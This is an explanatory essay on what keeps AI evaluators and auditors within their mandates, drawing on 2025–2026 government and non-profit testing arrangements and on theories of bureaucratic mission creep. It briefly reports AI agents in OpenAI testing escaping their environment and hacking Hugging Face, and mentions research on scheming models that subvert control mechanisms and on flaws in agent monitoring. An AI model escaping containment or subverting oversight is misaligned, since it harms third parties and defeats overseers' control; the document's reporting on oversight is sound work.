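# What keeps evaluators and auditors of AI systems within their mandates

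## Who examines AI systems and what their mandates say

AI evaluators are people or organisations that test an AI system, or its developer's safeguards for it, and report what they find. AI auditors check a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and give a conclusion that others can rely on. Both work under a mandate, which is the task, subject matter and powers that a law, a minister, a contract or their organisation's own charter gives them. Their principal is the party they act for, which may set or change the mandate. Evaluators often have privileged access to unreleased models and company records, and in much of their work nobody would physically or legally stop them from looking into something else or using what they learn for another purpose. In those cases, professional habit, training, reputation and organisational culture have to keep them within their mandate,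 as they have long done for judges, weapons inspectors and financial auditors.

Most bodies that examine advanced AI are evaluators and do not claim to be auditors. The UK's state testing body, the AI Security Institute, argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science is too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. Auditing bodies are newer still. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework set out four levels of assurance and made deep, secure access to non-public information a condition of any credible audit.

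### Government bodies

The AI Security Institute's mandate comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament. It sets the Institute's mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three initial functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The department specified that the Institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as safe and bears no responsibility for decisions to release one. Within those limits, the Institute has wide latitude. The department named four areas for early tests (dangerous uses such as weapons and cybercrime, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control)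 and expected the list to grow.

The government and AI developers could each stop the Institute from going further. The government can change the mandate by announcement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did so in February 2025, when he gave the Institute its present name and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus, as set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Developers can withhold unreleased models, which the Institute sees only under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister confirmed in October that the Institute was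 testing the latest generation. Neither check depends much on whether the Institute has overreached. A minister can correct overreach but has to notice it first, and a developer, or a foreign government with influence over one, can end the tests even if the testers have stayed within their mandate.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its mandate likewise comes from a cabinet member, the commerce secretary, who turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025. It too has relied on developers' consent for early access.

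The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from legislation, the AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines, each for purposes set out in the Act. A developer can contest a fine before the Court of Justice. An official who used those powers for other purposes would therefore face review by a court as well as by a superior. The Act does less for evaluators outside government. Large developers are advised, but not required, to engage them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

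### Non-profits and commercial firms

Outside government, most evaluators are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Apollo Research specialises in models that deceive their developers. Transluce studies how models behave and how well companies' own tests capture that behaviour.

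These groups have no statute or minister above them, so they write the first version of their mandate themselves. Apollo Research, for example, did so in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). "Scheming" had come to cover a range of behaviour in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo narrowed this to one question, whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors, and derived from it four claims that a developer ought to be able to make. About six weeks later, OpenAI adopted almost the same four claims as the subject of Apollo's work inside the company.

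The developer then adds a second layer of written terms, the scope agreement, which sets what an evaluator may examine, whom it may speak to and what it may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR could post it. Contract law can keep an evaluator to its task where the terms are specific. Where they are not, the main external check is the developer's power to refuse future access, which it can use as easily against an evaluator that reports a legitimate finding as against one that exceeds its scope.

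Commercial firms get their mandate from a client. In September 2026 Anthropic brought in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Anthropic pays for this work directly and has said that in the long run it would prefer pooled or government money. NPR found that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools by other companies. Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, has an arrangement with OpenAI under which its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. A paying client can end an engagement that extends into areas it doesn't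 want examined, but it has much less reason to complain when evaluators examine less than their mandate allows.

### Hard constraints, discretion and self-restraint

A hard constraint is a limit that holds whatever the overseer wants, such as a technical access control or an enforceable legal bar. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems, worked under one in the summer of 2026, when each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They would have had to get around these arrangements to take the source code home.

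Discretion is the choice a mandate leaves to those who carry it out. The AI Security Institute decides which risks to test for, and its rule of thumb is to focus on areas where the potential harm is greatest, where government has special expertise and where nobody else is already working. Another team could apply the same rule and choose different risks while being equally faithful to the mandate.

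Self-restraint means staying within a mandate when no physical or legal barrier prevents leaving it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is a possible example. It drew on two years of testing and contained findings with obvious consequences for policy, yet it was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is weak evidence, because the Institute sits inside a ministry and an outsider cannot tell whether its staff chose to hold back or expected an official to strike the advice out. Most claims about self-restraint have the same problem, since successful restraint leaves little evidence.

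### Four ways of leaving a mandate

Mission creep occurs when a body takes up new subjects without a decision by those entitled to change its mandate. The AI Security Institute has written that it "expanded our focus" over its first year, and that its societal impacts team had begun to consider whether AI could enable criminal misuse and social destabilisation. Whether that was mission creep depends on how one reads the founding paper. The paper said that the areas of testing would grow, which supports the Institute, but such a clause could excuse almost any addition. In October 2026 the AI minister announced that the Institute would help to develop ways of containing incidents with AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This was more clearly an expansion of the mandate itself, because a minister had assigned the new task.

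A body can also keep to its subject but use methods that nobody authorised. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The task included testing whether a model can hack, but it did not include hacking an outside company, and no person had approved that. The case is awkward for any account that relies on the tester's character, because the agents went outside the mandate without any tester deciding to do so.

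The companies worry most that evaluators will use their access or information for another purpose. The Straits Times reported that companies fear evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals. Under the professional norm that addresses this fear, an independent third party examines the sensitive material and passes on only the conclusion, which is how Apollo Research describes its usefulness to developers. An evaluator would also breach this norm by using a confidential finding to win a consulting contract or support a political campaign.

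The last way is to under-reach, or do too little, such as by omitting an unwelcome question or finding. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. A voluntary industry standard called AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR could report these figures because SecureBio had disclosed them. A captured evaluator, one that under-reaches to serve the interests of the party it examines, would hardly have published the shortfall. SecureBio ran out of time under terms it lacked the leverage to refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that the terms an evaluator accepts come down to "how much dignity they have".

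SecureBio's shortened test is documented with numbers, while the leak to a rival is so far a fear that companies have expressed. The lack of a documented leak does not show that evaluators rarely misuse access, because few of them had much access to misuse before the middle of 2026, and careful misuse would be hard to discover.

### From the July breach to the November agreements

After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate, with a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and Redwood separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access like an employee's, and on 12 September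 Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that he called "morally binding". In it, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed, among other things, to work with an external auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as support for its commitments under the Accord.

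Evaluators' access deepened over those months. For its June evaluation, METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, read the model's raw reasoning and study OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. By August, its researcher was reading internal code and documents and questioning technical staff. The November agreements extend to checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because tests on the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, whose causes arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks lie in a company's controls and procedures as much as in the model. But an evaluator who can read a codebase to look for one kind of fault can also read the rest of it, so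 greater access means relying more on the evaluator's self-restraint.

The November agreements are a large change from June, but they give assessors less access than Altman pledged. Mowshowitz made that criticism while welcoming the agreements, and Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to.

Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement quoted by CNBC, that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. AEF-1 is voluntary, and the audits that Illinois will require do not begin until 2028. The first public dispute came within three weeks of the November announcement, when Alex Meinke of Apollo wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer, which covered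 the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo was free to ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had turned down. Without that detail or a common standard to compare the offer against, an outsider cannot tell whether Apollo was asking for more than its mandate covered or OpenAI was granting less than the mandate required.

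## Why oversight bodies extend their work, and why many refuse to

Whether an overseer tends to exceed its mandate or fall short of it depends partly on what its leaders want. Economists and political scientists have argued about such motives since the 1960s, mostly in relation to government departments. Some hold that officials want larger budgets, others that they want an easier life, independence, interesting work or progress on a cause. An official who wants a larger budget will welcome a new task that comes with money, while one who wants independence may turn down the same task because it would bring quarrels with other agencies.

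### The budget-maximising bureau

The American economist William Niskanen built the first formal model in which officials always want to expand. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of a bureau tries to get the largest budget possible. He argued that pay, perks, reputation, power and the ability to make changes all grow with the budget, so even a public-spirited official would ask for more.

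Public funding gives the official an advantage in two ways. A bureau offers its sponsor (the legislature or ministry that pays for it) a whole programme for a lump sum, whereas a firm would charge for each unit. The bureau is also the only one that knows what the programme costs.

Suppose an inspectorate carries out Q inspections a year, which are worth 100Q − Q² to its sponsor and cost 40Q + Q², both in thousands of pounds. Each further inspection is worth a little less than the one before and costs a little more. An extra inspection adds about 100 − 2Q in value and 40 + 2Q in cost. These are equal at 15 inspections, which is the efficient output. At that level, the inspections are worth 1,275 and cost 825, leaving a gain of 450.

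The head of the inspectorate can get a larger budget than that. The sponsor would rather pay almost the full value of a programme than have no inspections, so the head proposes a bigger programme at a price equal to its full value. The only limit is that the budget must cover the cost, which it does up to 30 inspections. At that point the budget (100Q − Q²) and the cost (40Q + Q²) are both 2,100, and the sponsor gains nothing.

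The last 15 inspections cost 1,275 and are worth only 825, even though each inspection may be run at the lowest possible cost. Niskanen pointed out that a cost-effectiveness study of such a bureau would find no waste. Waste does appear if costs are low enough. If every inspection cost a flat 40, the head would stop at 50 inspections, where the sponsor's valuation peaks at 2,500. The work would cost 2,000, and the bureau would have 500 left over for things like unnecessary staff.

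Niskanen also expected officials to spend much of their time promoting demand for their services, for example by describing a public "need" that the state must meet regardless of cost.

### How well the model has held up

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that the sponsor in this model discloses the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose, although in practice legislatures make the final decision. Niskanen explained this passivity by arguing that legislators leave such choices to committees whose members want more of the service than their colleagues do, and that the full legislature will accept a committee's proposal if the alternative is nothing. Miller and Moe replied that studies of budgeting had found appropriations committees to be frugal, and that if a committee did inflate a budget, much of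 the blame would belong to the legislature for organising itself that way.

Even a sponsor that knows nothing about costs can protect itself by refusing to pay lump sums. *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (Conybeare, 1984) takes up a suggestion that the sponsor pay the same price for every unit, equal to what the last unit is worth to it. In the example above, the inspectorate would receive 100 − 2Q per inspection, which covers its costs only up to 20 inspections. The sponsor would keep 400 of the possible gain of 450. Most of the predicted excess therefore comes from the all-or-nothing offer, and much less from the official's ambition.

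Direct tests have mostly gone against the budget-maximizing model. An official who wants the largest possible budget would stop expanding output before it began to shrink the budget, so total spending on a service should fall when the service becomes more expensive to provide. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, found that existing research supported neither this prediction nor a related one about public employment. Conybeare reports that only six of the 19 estimates in the studies McGuire surveyed were of the size the model requires. Niskanen read the evidence more favourably in *A Reassessment* (1996). He counted a 1972 study of state and local services as support for the model, though Conybeare had counted it mostly as evidence against, but he conceded that the results conflicted and that the test could not be decisive.

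Surveys also find little desire among officials for more spending. In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the views of senior US civil servants with those of the public. Government Executive (2002) reported that the officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. Officials at the health department wanted less than the public on health care and AIDS research, their own agency's areas. Dolan noted that the officials also knew more than the public about current spending. Officials risk nothing by giving a researcher their opinion, so the survey is weaker evidence of how they behave in a budget negotiation.

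Niskanen thought the best evidence for his model came from school districts in Oregon and New York. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied districts where the school board proposed a budget and a fixed fallback budget applied if voters rejected it. Spending per pupil was about 15% higher where the fallback would not have kept the schools open than where it would. Miller and Moe, who criticized the model, thought this was its most realistic application because a large electorate is fairly passive and the board controls what goes to a vote.

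*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), a collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, reviewed the first two decades of tests of Niskanen's budget-maximizing model. Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, cites it in calling the record "mixed". Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, wrote that most tests had shown the model had limited validity. One chapter of the collection, Kiewiet's *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (1991), cites an estimate that rising public demand explains only about half of the growth of the public sector. Officials may have caused some of the rest, but Niskanen himself accepted that such figures cannot separate their influence from that of politicians. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that officials can push a budget too high when they control the proposal and the sponsor has a poor fallback.

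### Niskanen's revision

By 1996 Niskanen had dropped his best-known assumption, that officials try to maximize their bureau's budget. Their pay had turned out to depend only weakly on the budget's size. He instead adopted Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger's 1974 proposal that officials want slack, the difference between their budget and the lowest cost of the work the sponsor expects. Civil servants cannot take this money home, but they can spend it on extra staff or better offices, or use it to avoid having to manage closely. They also let the politicians who supervise them direct some of it to purposes those politicians choose.

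In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares two officials. One has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. The other has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second official.

In the inspection example, a head who wanted only slack would stop at 15 inspections, charge the full 1,275 and keep 450. If the sponsor bargained the price down, the head could protect some of the slack by doing less. Niskanen concluded that budgets would still be too large but that output might be too low. For an overseer, the revised model therefore predicts a well-funded body that does too little, rather than the mission creep predicted by the original model.

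Niskanen allowed for officials he called zealots, who were devoted to their bureau's output and would use any spare money to produce more of it. He thought they usually lost to colleagues and politicians who wanted to spend the money on other things.

### Autonomy and the choice of work

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies sometimes turn work down because their executives value autonomy at least as much as resources. By autonomy he meant having a task that is clearly the agency's own, with few rivals for it and few outsiders able to interfere. A new task can reduce autonomy even when it brings money. It may require staff with a different outlook, put the agency in competition with another department, or attract new critics. J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI for almost half a century, kept it out of narcotics enforcement because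 he feared that the work would expose his agents to bribery. The task would have brought money and staff, so a budget-maximiser would have taken it.

Wilson's executives do look for new tasks that nobody else performs, and they fight organisations that try to take over their existing ones. They avoid work that differs sharply from what their staff do well, are wary of joint ventures, and stay away from subjects on which the people they serve are divided. An agency might therefore take on a related task to keep a rival out, but refuse a better-funded one because that work would divide the agency's supporters.

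Wilson's account explains refusals that Niskanen's original model cannot, but it is harder to test. Wilson relied on case histories, and a reader could describe almost any decision after the fact as a defence of autonomy. The account is more useful when we can judge in advance how much conflict a task will bring and whether another body already does it.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, set out to refute the economic theory of bureaucracy but ended up developing his own version of it, starting with *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985). Dollery and Hamburger (1995) explain in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* that he stopped treating a bureau as one person with one aim. In his model, a larger budget benefits everyone in the bureau through more posts and better prospects, but it benefits junior staff most, while senior staff do the hard work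 of winning it. Senior staff often have better ways to improve their working lives, such as getting closer to policy and power, gaining more freedom, and handing routine management to someone else. They therefore turn their organisation into a small policy unit and move service delivery elsewhere, which Dunleavy called "bureau-shaping".

Senior officials also have more reason to seek a larger budget when their own agency spends the money. Dunleavy separated the core budget, which pays for the bureau's own staff and running costs, from the programme budget, which also includes money it passes on to others. The head of an agency that pays out pensions gains little from a larger programme budget and has to defend it in public. A regulator spends most of its budget on itself, so growth is more attractive to its senior staff. Its budget may still stay fairly small, because the firms it regulates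 bear much of the cost of its work. In Dunleavy's model, then, regulators' leaders may seek larger budgets, and they will choose the more interesting parts of the mandate.

### Expansion out of conviction

Some officials go beyond their mandate because they believe in its purpose. A factory inspector assigned to check machinery may notice a dangerous chemical store that her mandate doesn't cover. She gains nothing by investigating, but ignoring the store would feel like betraying the reason she took the job. People who care about a problem tend to apply to the agency that deals with it, and the agency has good reason to hire them because they work hard and often know the subject best.

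Topel (2023), in *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State*, turned this into a formal model of American regulators. An agency's mission attracts people who want more regulation than the public does. Courts and other branches of government know about the bias and push back, but imperfectly, so on average there is still too much regulation. The excess is greatest where oversight is weak and where the social problem does least harm. A likely reason for the latter is that even an unbiased official would regulate a grave danger strictly, so bias adds less. Topel recommends more precise legislation, because courts with clear text need not rely on the agency's reading of it.

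The argument is plausible, but it rests on a model rather than a count of cases. A person with strong beliefs and another job to go to may also resign where someone else would stretch the mandate or give in to the client. Niskanen called himself a zealot for efficiency, and Weimer recalls him advising students who feared pressure from clients to "keep your bags packed". Niskanen later left his post as chief economist at Ford because he would not prepare analyses supporting import quotas.

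### What a principal can see

All of these motives matter more when the principal cannot observe what its agent is doing. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the agent has somewhat different aims from the principal and knows more about the work. Supervision is also poorly rewarded. Niskanen noted that a legislator who spends months checking an agency does all the work and gets only a small share of the benefit.

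Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast showed in papers published in 1987 and 1989 that discovering overreach may not be enough to reverse it. Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants 20 inspections a year, the other wants 30 and the president wants 40, and they agree on a mandate of 30. If officials then carry out 38, the president, despite having agreed to 30, prefers the higher number and can veto a bill to restore the original one.

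For this reason McCubbins, Noll and Weingast stressed controls that apply before an agency makes a decision. A legislature can require the agency to announce its plans, hear objections and put its evidence on record. People affected by a decision then have the chance and the motive to alert legislators before it is final. Legislators no longer have to watch every step themselves, but they depend on somebody having a reason to complain.

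A principal has difficulty telling when an expert has done too much or too little, because judging whether a test was necessary takes much of the knowledge for which it hired the expert. An evaluator who asks for a company's training data may need it to answer the agreed question, or may be curious about something else, and a minister would hear the same technical explanation in either case. In the November dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, the right scope depended partly on where in a model's training a dangerous tendency could arise, and few people outside the two organisations could say. Checking the quality of the work does not show whether all of it was necessary, since the inspectorate that carries out 30 inspections in Niskanen's model does each of them properly.

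Unclear mandates add to the difficulty. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied this in a 1999 paper on career concerns, people's motive to work hard so that others will think them able. Observers have to infer talent from results, which also depend on effort and luck. Suppose they are as uncertain about an official's talent as about the luck in any one result. If she has a single task, they credit half of any unexpected improvement to talent, so an extra unit of effort raises their estimate of her talent by half a unit. If she has two tasks that draw on the same talent, each with its own luck, an extra unit of effort on either raises it by only a third of a unit. Because extra effort improves her reputation less, she does less in total.

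A vague mission weakens the incentive further. If outsiders don't know which task an agency is concentrating on, they may attribute a good result to extra attention and excuse a bad one as a low priority. This makes it hard to say that the agency has failed at any particular task.

Tirole has since examined agencies that adopt worthy aims beyond their main duty, such as competition authorities that pursue social responsibility and central banks that pursue climate goals. He worries that this mission creep, even when the new work is good, makes an agency less accountable because its original work becomes harder to judge. He also worries that the agency will come into conflict with institutions that already have the task, and will make policy without coordinating with them.

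### Predictions for AI evaluators

None of these works deals with AI evaluators, so their implications for a small, expert evaluator are predictions rather than findings. But Niskanen's definition of a bureau covers most AI evaluators. In 1996 he defined a bureau as an organisation that gets at least part of its income from grants or appropriations, and whose owners and staff cannot keep a surplus for themselves. He noted that most private non-profits fit this definition, as do government departments.

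Under his original model, the head of a state-funded evaluator would propose new areas of testing as a package to a ministry that cannot judge what they should cost, and would emphasise how serious the risks are. The evaluator would grow fastest where no other body could do the tests, because the ministry's only alternative would be to have none. A donor-funded evaluator would grow less if its donors could compare several applicants. Under the revised model, either kind of evaluator, once it had a secure grant, would run fewer or easier tests than the money allowed and spend the rest on research its staff enjoyed. A funder without technical staff would probably not notice the shortfall in testing.

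Wilson's account implies that an evaluator's leaders would often refuse work. They would decline to certify models as safe or to share responsibility for releasing them, because both would bring blame. They would also guard the kind of test they are known for and be reluctant to run joint projects with other evaluators. The AI Security Institute's position that an outside test cannot certify a system looks like an example. But the government excluded certification from the Institute's mandate at the start, so it is unclear whether the position reflects its leaders' preferences or their instructions.

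Like Dunleavy's regulators, an evaluator spends most of its money on its own staff and equipment, while the developer bears part of the cost of being examined. Its senior staff would therefore have some reason to seek a larger budget. They would have at least as much reason to hand repeat testing to contractors, or back to the developers, and keep the design of new methods and the briefing of ministers for themselves. The evaluator would then move closer to policy and do less of the testing its mandate requires.

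If evaluators extend their work mainly out of conviction, they would attract staff who already fear AI disasters, and these staff would ask for more access than the agreed question requires. Topel's model implies that the excess would be largest when they examine the least dangerous systems. Donors who share the staff's beliefs would supervise them poorly, because they would welcome the extra work. If the donors formally approved it, the evaluator would no longer be exceeding their mandate, but it could still be breaking its scope agreement with the developer.

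On the principal–agent view, somebody should catch overreach sooner than under-reach, since developers have much more reason to complain about overreach. Evaluators would also have less of the protection that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described. In their account, officials are safe because reversing them takes several parties' consent, but a developer that controls access can end an evaluation alone. An evaluator that needs to be invited back would therefore drift mostly in directions the developer tolerates. By the argument of Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, a body with several functions, such as the AI Security Institute, would also have weaker reputational incentives than a group known for a single measurement.

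Some situations would help tell these theories apart. Suppose a ministry offered an evaluator a larger grant to examine a divisive subject, such as political bias in chatbots. A head who wanted a larger budget would accept, and one who wanted autonomy would try to have the task given to someone else. A head who wanted slack would accept if nobody was going to check the work closely. Staff who had joined to prevent catastrophes would probably object that the subject was a distraction, regardless of the money.

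## How mission creep is identified and measured

A critic who accuses a body of mission creep is comparing its work at two dates. The critic needs a baseline, an account of what the mandate covered before the change, and has to show that nobody entitled to widen the mandate did so. Critics often leave the baseline unstated, so two people can agree on everything a body has done and still disagree about whether its mission has crept, because one uses its statute as the baseline and the other uses their memory of its past work.

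### Four baselines

A critic can measure mission creep against the text of the mandate, what the body's founders intended, its past practice, or what the public needs now. Critics using different standards can reach different conclusions about the same work. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds.

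Under its statute, the SEC may make rules "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Taken literally, this lets it serve the public even where investors gain nothing. Most commentators reject that reading and judge the SEC by what they take to be the founders' intent in 1934, which was to protect investors. But they apply this standard unevenly. Many complain that the SEC enforces the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a law against bribing foreign officials, while few object that it supervises investment advisers, a task Congress added in 1940, or promotes efficient markets, an aim added in 1996. Judged by past practice, enforcing the bribery law is ordinary work for the SEC, which had pursued it vigorously for about 15 years when Lee wrote. Judging it by present need would mean asking how much harm foreign bribery does and whether another agency could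 police it better.

The mandate's text is the best starting point because the principal approved it and anyone can check it, but it is often too broad to settle a dispute. Founders' intent can help clarify a vague phrase, although founders often wanted different things and a later legislature may want something else. Past practice shows what the principal has tolerated. It is unsafe as the only baseline, because a body that has exceeded its mandate for years can cite those years as precedent. Present need is a reason to ask for a wider mandate, but if it were the baseline, no useful extension would count as mission creep.

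### Lee's account of the core mission

Many accusations of mission creep are based on an agency's core mission, which is narrower than its whole mandate. Lee describes a common belief, which he calls the core mission model, that every agency should have one narrow purpose and concentrate on it. On this view, legislators should not give an agency tasks outside its core mission, and an agency that receives such tasks should spend little on them. The agency also should not read its statute broadly to take up outside work, even useful work.

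Statutes rarely name an agency's core mission. According to Lee, the core mission usually covers only those legal duties that fit together, and the agency's earliest duty tends to determine which ones fit. This is partly because managers find it easier to lead staff who share a purpose, and partly because some tasks make each other easier while others interfere with each other. The legal scholar Eric Biber, on whose work Lee draws, argued that agencies do too much of the work that fits together and too little of the work that conflicts with it.

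Lee accepts that a narrow purpose helps an agency by lowering what he calls intra-agency coordination costs, meaning the effort of giving staff the motivation and expertise for a task and balancing it against the agency's other aims. For example, when Congress gave the SEC authority over an aspect of shareholder ballots, the SEC's staff already regulated other aspects of those ballots and cared about investors, whereas the Food and Drug Administration would have had to start from nothing.

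Lee objects that the public is also harmed when an agency neglects work it has been assigned. Congress told the US Forest Service to protect wildlife as well as produce timber. Through the 1980s, the agency was slow to gather information on species such as the spotted owl, and a bitter conflict between loggers and environmentalists followed. Before the mortgage crisis of 2007, the Federal Reserve had authority over consumer credit but treated it as less important than the soundness of banks. In both cases, the neglected task fitted badly with the agency's core mission, but Lee points out that a poor fit is little indication of how urgent a problem is.

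Congress could instead give every such task to a better-suited agency, but that has costs too. Agencies then have to settle conflicts with one another, and they may pay twice for the same expertise. Lee's rule of thumb is to add up all the costs. An agency should receive a task outside its core mission if:

extra internal cost < saving on coordination between agencies + saving on duplication

Suppose a food regulator would have to spend £5 million a year to police advertising claims about diets, and an advertising regulator could do it for £2 million. But if the advertising regulator got the task, it would also need £3 million for a laboratory that the food regulator already has, and the two would spend £2 million settling disputes. Choosing the food regulator adds £3 million in internal costs but saves £5 million on the laboratory and disputes, so it should get the task. Lee does not expect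 anyone to know such figures exactly.

These objections refute a common argument that work must be improper because it lies outside the core mission. They do not establish when mission creep has occurred, because Lee concentrates on tasks that Congress has assigned. He sets aside agencies that widen their own mandates by reading them broadly, partly because courts can strike such readings down. Most AI evaluators have no court checking how they read their mandates, so for them, widening their own mandates is the more important problem.

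### A test in four steps

A critic who wants to show mission creep can ask four questions in order:

1. What changed? Compare the mandate with the work at two dates, looking separately at subjects, methods and uses of information. A new name or a new team may involve no new work.
2. Who decided? Look for the earliest document that proposes or orders the work, since a minister may announce something that staff began a year before.
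3. Under what authority? A minister can widen a remit that a minister wrote, but cannot widen one fixed by statute. The board of a non-profit can widen its charter, but it needs the developer's consent to widen a scope agreement.
4. At what cost to the original task? Compare the amount, speed and quality of the original work before and after.

Whether growth counts as mission creep does not depend on how much harm it does, but the harm does affect how concerned people should be. A legislature can ruin an agency's original work by adding tasks it is fully entitled to assign, and unauthorised work may be harmless.

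Silence from the principal makes the second and third questions harder to answer. A ministry that pays for new work year after year may have approved it or may not have noticed it. It seems fair to treat silence as approval only if the body told its principal plainly what it was doing.

Harm to an evaluator's original work is the hardest part of mission creep to establish. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) reports Biber's argument that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. A new task that produces a number, such as a count of models tested, could therefore crowd out an older one whose results nobody counts. Krause's *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (2025) warns that measures of separate tasks do not add up to a measure of how well an agency works, and that an agency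 can look bad because of events beyond its control. Useful records for an AI evaluator would include staff hours on each subject and the number and length of tests in its original areas. Even a clear fall in the original work would not prove that new work caused it, because developers may have allowed less time for testing.

### Carrigan's studies of agencies with several mandates

The best statistical evidence on how extra tasks affect regulators' performance comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), which tested the belief that regulators do badly when they also have other jobs. That belief had shaped the US government's response to the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, but it also collected revenue from the industry and promoted its development. The interior secretary blamed these conflicting missions and divided the agency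 into three.

Carrigan measured performance with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office introduced in 2002. *National Performance Mandates and Intergovernmental Collaboration* explains that the tool covered a programme's purpose and design, planning, management and results. Carrigan compared how well regulators with and without other functions met their goals, then used a survey of federal employees to see whether unclear priorities could explain the difference. He also studied the Minerals Management Service in depth and built a formal model of when a politician would benefit more from combining two functions than from separating them.

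Regulators with other functions performed worse, but Carrigan concluded that separating the functions can be worse still, because two jobs may conflict and yet depend on close coordination. In 2010, for example, defenders of the Federal Reserve argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy. Keeping the two groups of staff apart within an agency can make their priorities clearer, but it also makes it harder for them to share what they know. The public and its representatives may also favour one of the goals, whatever the agency's structure. Carrigan (2017) developed this argument in a book of the same title.

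Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure how their work related to the agency's priorities. The usual remedies are to rank the goals or separate them, but ranking can lead staff to neglect the goals at the bottom, and separation can cause failures of coordination.

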